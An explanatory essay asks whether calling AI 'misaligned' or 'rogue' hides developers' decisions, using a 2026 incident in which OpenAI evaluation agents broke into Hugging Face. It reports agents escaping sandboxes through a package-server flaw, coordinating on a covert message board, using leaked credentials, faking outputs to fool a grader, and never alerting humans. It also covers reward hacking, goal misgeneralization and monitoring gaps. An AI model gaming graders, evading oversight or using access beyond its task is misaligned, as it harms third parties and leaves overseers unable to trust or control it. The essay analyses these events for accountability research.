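# Does calling an AI "misaligned" or "rogue" hide the decisions of the company that built it?

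## What misalignment means, and what it means to be responsible

When an AI system does harm that nobody ordered, people often call it "misaligned" or "rogue". "Misaligned" is a technical term meaning that the system pursued ends, or used means, that its developer did not intend. "Rogue" is a popular term that usually suggests the system has a will of its own. Both words describe the system, and critics say they draw attention away from the company's decisions about how to train it, how to test it and when to let it run.

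The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others to use, can be accurately described in two ways. One is that OpenAI's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into another company's systems. The other is that OpenAI tested the hacking skill of models with reduced safeguards, decided after an alarm in June that its evaluation did not need to stop, and ended up with a break-in at another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports the break-in and the reduced safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the alarm and the decision to continue.

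Making the AI the subject of a sentence may hide what the company decided. Defenders of the word "misaligned" reply that it already means a failure by the developer, and that the people who warn most about misalignment are among developers' harshest critics. The dispute is partly about what the words mean, so it helps to define them first.

### How a model comes to act

The AI models in dispute are very large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. Rather than writing a model's behaviour line by line, the developer chooses a measure of success, lets the model make attempts, and runs a procedure that adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, engineers call the score a reward.

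The reward is a stand-in for what the developer wants. In one well-known case, which OpenAI recalls in its account of the intrusion, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over and never finished the course. Engineers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the system in such cases is often optimizing the objective exactly as written, but the designers wrote something other than what they wanted. Sometimes the scoring rule is at fault and needs to be changed, and sometimes the rule is reasonable but the training environment has a bug or lacks a constraint. The line between these problems isn't sharp, but whoever set up the training is responsible for fixing either one.

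A model becomes an agent when a developer gives it tools and lets it take many steps toward a goal without approval for each one. Agents can read email, browse the web, write code and operate other software, as The Indian Express explains in its coverage of the intrusion, so their errors can do damage outside a conversation. Before release, and often during training, the developer runs the agent in a test environment, usually a sandbox. OpenAI describes a sandbox as an isolated virtual computer that limits what code a model can run and whether its actions can reach the outside world. The developer also decides what to connect to the sandbox, what to block and what to monitor.

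### Two routes to the wrong goal

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define misalignment more narrowly than general usage does in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper. On their definition, it occurs when an AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". A system "knows" in this sense if the reason for its harmful output lies in the system itself or in the process that trained it, so that one could in principle find the reason there. The system need not be aware in the way a human is. If a chatbot jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral, and nobody told it about the funeral, the reason for the harm lies outside the system, and they class the case as a mistake. If a loan-screening system rejects applicants because some part of it responds to their membership of a minority group, that is misalignment, even though the system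 isn't plotting anything.

Under this definition, an AI is aligned if it does what its developer intended, so an aligned AI can still be harmful. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that future AI with general intelligence would carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by people even if it were aligned. A system that faithfully carried out its developer's own reckless plan would also count as aligned.

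One way a system can acquire an aim its developer did not intend is through a wrongly specified objective. Engineers call the result specification gaming, and reward hacking in training is its best-known form. Shah, Irpan and colleagues imagine an AI trader whose training rewards it for making money and penalizes it for getting caught insider trading. Those signals reward undetected fraud, although the developer wanted the AI to trade profitably and honestly. The habit can also persist after training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes what a model learns to exploit during training from what the finished model does when a user's task has a flaw, and notes that the second may often grow out of the first.

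Misalignment can also arise when the objective is right but the system learns the wrong goal from it, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a simple example in which a video game agent is rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training, collecting the coin nearly always coincides with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learns to go to the end of the level. When collecting the coin requires going somewhere else, the agent still goes to the end.

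*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), an earlier DeepMind paper with the same first author, explains why this can happen. Training searches through possible settings of a model's adjustable numbers and picks one that scores well on the training data. Two settings may both score well there and still behave differently on new data. Which one the developer gets depends on biases built into the learning method and on chance, such as the random numbers from which training starts.

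In one of their experiments, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and during training an expert bot showed the way. The researchers then swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following the bot despite repeated penalties, which it could observe, even though it had only ever been rewarded for the correct order. The researchers count this as a wrong goal rather than a breakdown because the agent still steered skilfully around obstacles. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it just got stuck, so they don't count that as a wrong goal.

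By their definition, a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view the behaviour as performing that task well. The model doesn't need to have a "desire" or represent the goal internally. In this technical sense, saying "the AI pursued its own goal" doesn't imply that the AI rebelled.

It is easy to hold a developer responsible for a wrongly specified objective, because the developer wrote it. Goal misgeneralization, where the instructions were right but the machine learned something else, is a weaker excuse than it seems, because developers also choose the situations the machine trains on. In another of the experiments, an agent in a small grid world earned points for apples, lost them when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. The researchers trained one agent only on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In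 episodes of 200 steps, it kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone and collected fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps did not have this problem, although the reward was the same and only the range of situations differed. In a toy world, the missing situation is easy to identify once someone has seen the failure. But nobody can list in advance all the situations for a model that will meet millions of users and tasks, so it is a real question how much its developer should have foreseen.

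### Sorting harms by where they come from

Misalignment is one entry in a common division of AI risk by source. In their 2025 paper Shah and colleagues distinguish four areas.

| Risk area | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | A system gives persuasive answers that it "knows" to be false |
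| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | An agent running a power grid overloads a line that needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems interact, and no change to just one of them would have prevented the harm | AI systems gradually take over political and economic decisions |

They group harms that call for similar countermeasures, and they say the scheme is "not a categorization", since the areas overlap and do not cover everything. The countermeasure for misuse is to keep bad actors away from dangerous capabilities, while for misalignment it is to train the model better and monitor it as one would an untrusted employee.

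The scheme is sensible for that purpose, but it is a poor guide to who must answer for a harm. If a developer sees a warning, understands it and carries on, the resulting harm is not misuse, because no user asked for it. The structural category comes closest, because it covers incentives and culture, but it excludes harms that one party could have prevented by acting differently. The event then has to be classified by what the model did, as misalignment or as a mistake, which leaves no category for the developer's decision to carry on. Shah and colleagues also call both sources of misalignment "properties of the AI system itself", reasoning that examining the model is enough to detect them. That works for an engineer looking for the fault, but anyone who wants to know who chose the reward function has to look beyond the model. The paper's account leaves room for this, since it lists incorrect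 training data and reward functions among the reasons for misalignment.

The complaint that such schemes stop too early predates today's AI systems. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to the then-prevailing division of risks into misuse and accidents. They argued that both categories tend to pick out only the last causal step, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Their example was the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's brittle vision system, which was a convenient explanation but a wrong one. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors,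 and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add a structural perspective, a way of studying how competition and incentives make harm likely whoever is in charge. This adds earlier causes to the explanation but does not settle who is to blame, and it can shift attention from the company to the market it competes in.

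Intentions are also hard to see from outside a company. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, used more than 200 recorded incidents to identify six mechanisms of harm, three intentional and three unintentional. She grants that intention is a spectrum and that many cases fall in the middle, where developers or the firms that deploy a system neglect to consider its effects or recklessly disregard foreseeable harm. Classifying these cases with certainty requires knowing how the companies made their decisions, which outsiders generally do not, so she treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. That is a fair rule for a researcher, but it means that harm caused by a company's recklessness is classified as unintentional unless outsiders can see evidence of how the company made its decisions.

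### Sorting harms by whose actions led to them

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) uses a decision tree to classify society-wide harms from AI by accountability, based on whose actions led to the risk, whether those people acted as a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. If no single group is primarily accountable for creating the technology, the harm belongs under "diffusion of responsibility". Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs from many firms together drove down the US stock market within minutes. If there is such a group, the type of harm depends on what its members expected and intended. The harm was "bigger than expected" if they foresaw no major impact, and "worse than expected" if they foresaw a large impact but no substantial risk. If they foresaw the harm but didn't aim at it, Critch and Russell call it "willful indifference". The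 last two types, weaponization by criminals and by states, cover intended harm.

Two of Critch and Russell's invented stories show what their classification adds to a division by source. In one, a company sells software that mediates between governments. The software learns to keep its users engaged by producing ever more complicated agreements, which leave the governments dependent on it. In the other, a company's automated testing system learns to win users by causing them to create problems for each other that only the company's tools can solve. Employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy. The two engineering failures are nearly the same, so a division by source would group them together. Critch and Russell put the mediator under "worse than expected" and the testing system under "willful indifference" because of what the people in charge knew and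 did.

Their tree includes a question about what the creators expected, but none about what they should have expected. A developer that took every reasonable precaution and one that never looked for problems can therefore end up on the same branch, because both can say the outcome was worse than they expected.

### Four things that "responsible" can mean

Suppose a dog gets out through a garden gate and bites a passer-by. The owner had known for weeks that the latch was broken.

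Someone or something is causally responsible for a harm if it was a cause of that harm, whether or not it is to blame. The dog, the owner who left the latch unrepaired, and the gust of wind that blew the gate open are all causally responsible. Someone is morally responsible if they are a fit target of blame or praise for what happened. Few people would seriously blame the dog, and nobody blames the wind. People blame the owner, but they would blame her less if the gate had been sound and a stranger had forced it open.

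Accountability is having to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. If a local official can summon the owner, question her and order her to muzzle the dog, she is accountable to that official. She may have a good explanation, and so be accountable for the bite without being at fault. Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or bear a penalty for it. It need not follow blame, since a legal system could make even the most careful owner pay for the victim's treatment, or exempt a careless one.

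"The models broke into Hugging Face" is a true statement about causal responsibility. It doesn't settle whether OpenAI was to blame, to whom the company must explain itself, or whether it must pay anyone. Readers go wrong when they assume that identifying the models as the cause also answers those three questions.

Unlike a dog's owner, a developer makes the AI and chooses its objective, training situations, tools and restrictions, which counts against the developer. But an AI agent can also do something that at least resembles drawing up a plan and writing out its reasons, which a dog cannot do, and this may count in the developer's favor. Some philosophers hold that when a machine acts in ways its makers could not predict, there may be a "responsibility gap", in which harm occurs but no human can fairly be blamed.

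## The Hugging Face intrusion of 2026 and the decisions behind it

Most of what the public knows about the intrusion comes from OpenAI, Hugging Face, and three outside researchers whom OpenAI invited to read its agents' records. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report with a dated log of events. The outside researchers published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) the same day. Two of them are from METR, which tests AI models, and one is from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The public record is detailed about what the agents did, but much less so about why OpenAI's staff made the decisions they did.

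### The test

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a standard set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test on its own computers. ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in it, according to the Hugging Face timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

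The agents in the attack ran on two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The other was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents ran on the research model.

The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet connection, but they could all fetch software packages from the same server inside OpenAI's research network. OpenAI had switched off its classifiers, the programs that normally screen a model's work for dangerous hacking, because it wanted to know what the models could do without restrictions.

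### Warnings from May to July

Agents had begun misusing the package server during training. On 12 May one of them needed a missing file and left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, turning the server into an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way through the server to the internet. Around that date an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and instances of forbidden internet access. This is the first observation by staff in OpenAI's account, which does not include what the team did about it.

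Also on 26 May, other OpenAI agents found leaked credentials belonging to six Hugging Face users and used them to create a repository on the site. This was more than six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, though OpenAI has no evidence that it led to the intrusion.

On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package server. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside the research network. The staff on call traced it to the ExploitGym run, saw that agents were using the server as a message board, and advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents continued for another week, until their traffic brought the server down late on 4 July. After another alert on 5 July, responders found the administrator-level break-in. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and over two days rebuilt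 the server and fixed the vulnerability the agents had used. OpenAI's cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI says the message board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders of its incident response when they dealt with the July break-in. But the on-call staff had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen agents using it in May. The leaders either did not receive this information or did not recognise its significance. Axios read the report as showing that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

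### The intrusion and its discovery

Apart from one run in June, the earliest agent run that Wijk and colleagues reviewed began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. According to OpenAI's log, agents reached the public internet at 00:06 on 8 July through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same server. Later that day they set up a new message board because the rebuild had erased the old one. On 10 July an agent found more leaked credentials of Hugging Face users and posted them for the other agents.

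Early on 11 July an agent got Hugging Face's production systems to disclose internal data, and that afternoon agents began running their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from one foothold to administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. They eventually ran code on 41 of its production server workers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials and some private data. On the way they broke into a sandbox that another company's customer had rented and stored files in a stranger's account at an organisation that OpenAI does not name.

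Then, around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues list as the main coordinators of the attack. The researchers think some outside process killed them but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, before OpenAI had noticed the attack.

Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the break-in to an "autonomous AI agent system" and reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets the company hosts. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

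Two days later a monitoring tool flagged agents' activity inside OpenAI's network, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and wrote to Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its own break-in. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) identifies this as the moment OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) published a statement on 21 July.

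Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model itself. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint, or saved version, from the same family that was still running with little traffic.

The accounts differ on some dates. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, while OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems from 11 July. Hugging Face's timeline probably starts earlier because the company worked from logs on an outside sandbox that the agents had used as a staging post. Willison lists OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face under 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI does.

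*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), the best-known critical account, counts 64 days from the first observation on 26 May to the last checkpoint on 29 July. Its dates mostly match OpenAI's report, but some details do not. It places about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the June message board, but those figures belong to the board of 8 to 13 July. It states that the team took no shutdown action in May, which OpenAI's report neither confirms nor contradicts. Its timeline goes from the alert on 19 July to the shutdown of the models on 23 July, and omits that OpenAI began halting the test on 19 July.

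### What nobody told the agents to do

The agents had instructions to use one specified flaw in each target, with a warning that any other approach would fail. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, handed out hundreds of assignments. Others gave up their own chance of a passing score to run experiments for the group. One agent, pressed by another to honour its commitment, agreed to an experiment that would almost certainly ruin its own task.

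Agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found faked outputs in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all from small trials. The agents' written reasoning showed that they meant to fool the automated grader, and the researchers found only rare, weak signs that the agents were trying to deceive people.

The agents' reasoning also suggests that they did not attack Hugging Face because they misunderstood the task. In the samples they checked for this, Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task, and many in which an agent wrote that it was out of bounds. One noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. In July, before the two August reports, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI had not known it was hacking, and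 quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". The transcripts support the employee's claim better than Fortune's. A few agents held back, including one that refused to take part in what it called malicious activity and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. Across all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, the researchers found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

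Nobody ordered any of this, but when OpenAI reviewed its training records after the incident, it found that agents had been rewarded for similar behaviour that went outside the bounds of their tasks. One task required a social media post to carry a particular time, which the agent had no means of setting. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time, and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Agents had also learned in training to pass messages through improvised channels. OpenAI thinks this was probably because it had taught them to collaborate through an official one.

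### What the agents were looking for

In the passage that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face says the whole intrusion was "an attempt to cheat the evaluation" by agents that had inferred that the company might host the benchmark's solutions. OpenAI's report also describes agents trying to find or steal the answers, a form of reward hacking.

Wijk and colleagues disagree in part: they think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags for their tasks, so they had little need to steal them. But they had inferred from the paper that describes ExploitGym that the grader would also check how they had obtained each flag. The researchers had an AI system sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It judged that about 60% mainly wanted to learn about the grader,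 and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The researchers did not check these labels closely, and they say the two aims are hard to tell apart.

On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score by cheating. If Wijk and colleagues are right, though, the break-in was pointless even as a way to cheat. OpenAI's grader did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out.

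### Would the intrusion have happened without each decision?

A decision was a cause of the intrusion if the intrusion would not have happened without it. Many decisions can meet that test, and so can the agents' own actions. Meeting it establishes causal responsibility but not blame. The answers below are judgements about what would have happened without each decision, and most of the evidence for them comes from OpenAI.

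**Reducing the safeguards.** After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. With the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial coding product, the rate could fall to less than 1% of what it was with the lighter instructions OpenAI uses to test research models. If this preliminary result holds, the product's safeguards would have made the intrusion far less likely. It would still have been possible, since 1% of 700 agents is seven, and a single agent found the leaked credentials that made the intrusion possible. Wijk and colleagues did not study the classifiers but think they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI had a good reason to switch the classifiers off, since they would have spoiled the measurement. It is less clear why the test also needed the lighter instructions.

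OpenAI connected the sandboxes to a shared package server. On 9 July an agent that had broken out of its sandbox tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's network controls stopped it. The agent then got out through the package server. This is strong evidence that without the shared server the intrusion would not have happened, or at least not that week. OpenAI did not know about the flaw the agents used in July, but it knew from 5 July that agents had just taken over the same server through another previously unknown flaw.

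If OpenAI had chosen solvable tasks and a smaller run, an attack like this one would probably not have happened. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, and these account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to work for days, and let some reason far more than its products allow. The longer agents were allowed to work, the more likely they were to join the board. Nobody set out to give the agents impossible tasks, however, and it isn't always easy to tell in advance whether a flaw can be exploited.

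**Training the research model.** OpenAI chose to train for persistence and collaboration, and failed to notice that its training also rewarded rule-breaking. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part in the intrusion, so the research model was not the only one capable of this behaviour. But there were few of them, and in the central steps they mostly repeated or used what the research model's agents had found. Without the research model, the attack would probably have been smaller and might not have begun.

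The decision on 27 June to let the run continue may have made little difference on its own, because the July intrusion came from a different run, on a rebuilt server, through a different flaw. Stopping the June run would have prevented the intrusion only if it had led OpenAI to investigate the message board and keep the tests closed until it understood what the agents were doing.

The May observation may have mattered more. The agents that rebuilt the board on 8 July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board and the route to the internet were open. Closing both in May might have changed what that model learned, which stopping a test in late June could not have done.

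If OpenAI had not decided to resume on 7 July, the intrusion would not have happened when it did, because it grew directly out of the runs the company then launched. Delay alone would only have postponed the problem, since the flaw in the server was still there. Closer monitoring could have changed the outcome. OpenAI already had AI systems that read its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had used them mainly on its staff's coding agents and much less on research runs. It claims that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and an alert helps only if the people who receive it stop the run, whereas on 27 June they had received one and let the run continue.

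OpenAI's slowness after 13 July left the test running on 19 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. The delay cannot have caused the earlier intrusion, which was already over by 13 July.

### Who has examined these decisions

The outside researchers limited their review to seven questions agreed with OpenAI. These covered which models were involved, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, whether they hid anything, how they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The review did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies, or how the behaviour arose in training. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues put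 the start at 26 June, but nearly everything they read dates from 7 July or later, after the decision to resume.

They disclose other limits. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They write that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. Because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for the analysis. They did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

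Official investigators can demand documents and testimony that an invited reviewer cannot. In their article of 3 November, Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. California's attorney general has served a subpoena as part of a continuing investigation. Florida seems to have already gone to court, since the article cites a plaintiff's motion for a temporary injunction. Its source for the coalition appears to be a letter about federal AI regulation, so the coalition may not be conducting an investigation. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry appears to cover Anthropic as well as OpenAI, judging by the New York Times article of 30 September that Nguyen and colleagues cite.

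None of these inquiries seems to have added much to the public record by early November. Nguyen and colleagues trace nearly everything known about the case to the two August reports, Hugging Face's timeline, and a talk by OpenAI's security researchers at the Black Hat conference. They suspect the record is incomplete, since outside researchers and other companies have disclosed at least a dozen other security incidents involving OpenAI.

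OpenAI has fired three researchers who, in Nguyen and colleagues' words, "raised alarms about the internal processes". NPR published the researchers' first interview since their dismissal on 23 October. Nguyen and colleagues call the firing "telling", but they give neither OpenAI's reasons nor the researchers' account, and the sequence alone does not show that OpenAI fired them for raising alarms. What the three warned about, and when, also matters. A warning about the ExploitGym runs before 7 July would be one more signal that OpenAI had and did not act on. A later warning would be better evidence of how the company treats internal criticism than of why the intrusion happened.

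## The spread of language that makes the AI the actor

The August 2026 reports on the Hugging Face intrusion describe both what the agents did and what OpenAI's staff decided. A headline has room for only one subject, and in much of the coverage that was the agents. Machine-as-actor language presents the AI system as the one acting and leaves out the people who built or ran it. It relies on a few ordinary features of English, which are easier to judge separately.

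### How the grammar works

The simplest way to present the AI as the actor is to make it the subject of an active verb. OpenAI did this in August when it wrote that its models "circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet". This wording doesn't commit the writer to the view that the models have a will, since English also uses active verbs for things without minds, as in "storms sink ships". But it leaves out who set up the controls.

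Using verbs such as "wanted", "cheated" and "escaped" commits the writer to further assumptions about the AI. To escape, one has to be confined and trying to get out, and to cheat, one has to break a rule. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, add nouns such as "reasoning" and the verb "ignore", since only something that could pay attention can ignore anything. They quote an earlier complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1976 criticised researchers for naming the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. He advised them to call it G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something.

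Passives and abstract nouns can remove people from a sentence. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its usual safeguards "were intentionally not enabled during this evaluation". The wording makes clear that this was deliberate but leaves out who decided it. The same statement describes the models as having "reduced cyber refusals". Somebody decided to make the models less likely to refuse hacking requests, but the phrase presents that decision as a property of the models.

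It would be unfair to judge the company on one passive sentence, because elsewhere in the post OpenAI reports the same choice with itself as the subject: "We estimate maximal cyber capabilities by running this evaluation without production classifiers". The post's account of what happened is 15 sentences long. The models act in eight of them. OpenAI or its staff are the subject of four, in which they estimate capabilities, discover the unusual activity, work with Hugging Face and thank it. Only the sentence about estimating capabilities contains a decision that helped cause the break-in.

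### One sentence rewritten

OpenAI wrote in July that, to get online, "the models identified and exploited a zero-day vulnerability" in the server that supplied their software packages. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Each rewriting below is a defensible summary of this event, except for the desire that one of them adds.

| Version | Wording | What it leaves out |
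|---|---|---|
| The AI has a will | The models wanted to get online, so they broke out through a flaw nobody knew about. | OpenAI, the test, and the decision to connect the sandboxes to a shared server |
| The company acts | OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, on a network with a route to the internet. | That nobody told the models to take that route, and that they had to find the flaw first |
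| Nobody acts | Internet access was obtained through an unknown flaw during an internal evaluation. | Both the company and the models |

In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) recommend something close to the version with the company as subject. They want writers to describe computer systems by what people build or use them to do, and to attribute agency to those people. They admit the results can be longer and a little clunky.

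A writer who follows this advice loses little information when describing a program that transcribes speech, but loses more in the July case. A reader of the company version might think an engineer had left a connection open, when in fact the agents had to find their own way out. A sentence can include both parts: OpenAI switched off its classifiers and connected the test to a shared server, and its models, which had instructions to do something else, found and used an unknown flaw in that server. That sentence is accurate but too long for a headline.

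### From Wiener's warning to "rogue AI"

Early warnings about machines with the wrong goals treated people as the actors. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that people who give a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. In his account, people choose the machine's purpose, so a wrong purpose is their mistake.

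In May 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, published an essay titled *How Rogue AIs May Arise*. The title makes the machine the subject, though the essay also considers people who might build a dangerous system on purpose. The same year, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues, divided those risks into malicious use, AI races, organizational risks and rogue AIs. A company that cuts corners to beat a competitor falls under AI races, while a machine that escapes its controls falls under rogue AIs, even if the cut corners allowed the escape. The July intrusion would fall under at least two of the four categories.

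Journalists seem to have introduced the word "rogue" to describe that intrusion. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), a report for the German broadcaster DW, attributed the word to OpenAI, but the company's post does not contain it. The post calls the models "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of "a significant security incident". Nine days later, the Associated Press report *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) referred to OpenAI's "rogue models" as though the description were settled.

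Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, a column for Fortune, argues that such words are convenient for AI companies because humans seem less responsible if the public believes that agents act autonomously. That may be true, but a company can benefit from a word it did not introduce. Public bodies write this way too. Ahmed quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, on a case involving agents that ran on Anthropic's Mythos model. One agent invented online identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. The institute wrote that "some of the agents being tested" had engaged in harmful activity, a phrase that leaves out who was testing them.

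The wording also doesn't reliably show what a speaker thinks of the companies. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes two experts who reacted to OpenAI's July statement. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute wrote that the model "wanted to do well on an exam" and that "The AI itself was the attacker." He then demanded that the government be able to see what AI companies are building. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to "rogue" and "loss of human control". In her view, these terms stop people from distinguishing autonomy from a faulty reward on a task the system was directed to do. Wildeford argues for stricter oversight of AI companies in the language that critics say protects them.

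### What researchers have counted

The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which collects risks from existing classifications, is one of two research projects that have tried to measure this kind of language. For its first version, in 2024, Peter Slattery and colleagues gathered 777 risks from 43 documents and recorded whether each document presented an AI or a human as the cause. They coded 51% of the risks as caused by an AI and 34% as caused by a human, with the rest unclear or attributed to something else. They also coded 65% as arising after a system's deployment and 10% as arising before it.

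These figures describe how authors present risks, most of which have not happened. If a hiring program discriminates because its engineers chose poor data, the case can go in either category, depending on the author's phrasing. The figures on timing may matter more to the critics. Developers make decisions about training and testing before deployment, and the July intrusion took place during a test. A literature that places most of the danger after deployment pays less attention to those decisions, whether its sentences name the AI or the company as the actor.

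Myra Cheng and colleagues built AnthroScore, also in 2024, to measure how human a text makes something sound. The method hides the name of the thing in a sentence and uses a language model to estimate how likely different pronouns are to fill the gap. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of human pronouns, such as "she" and "he", to the probability of "it". A positive score means the sentence reads as if it were about a person. Scores rose steadily over about 15 years of research papers and were highest in papers about language models. News headlines scored higher than the research papers they reported on.

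This is good evidence that human-like wording has spread, and that some of it is added as research passes from laboratories to newspapers. But human-like wording is only part of the language that makes the AI the actor. "The software breached the server" would probably get a low score, although it leaves the company out. "OpenAI trained a model that wanted to win" would score higher, although it names the company that did the training. To test the critics' claim directly, a researcher would have to count how often reports of actual harms name a company or person as having decided something.

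### How companies described their own incidents

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did nearly the opposite of blaming them, although one would expect companies to blame their models if they used this language to protect themselves.

Two days after OpenAI's July statement, Anthropic began checking the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. As in OpenAI's test, a model had to retrieve a hidden string, in this case from a fictional company's computer. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environment, had noticed.

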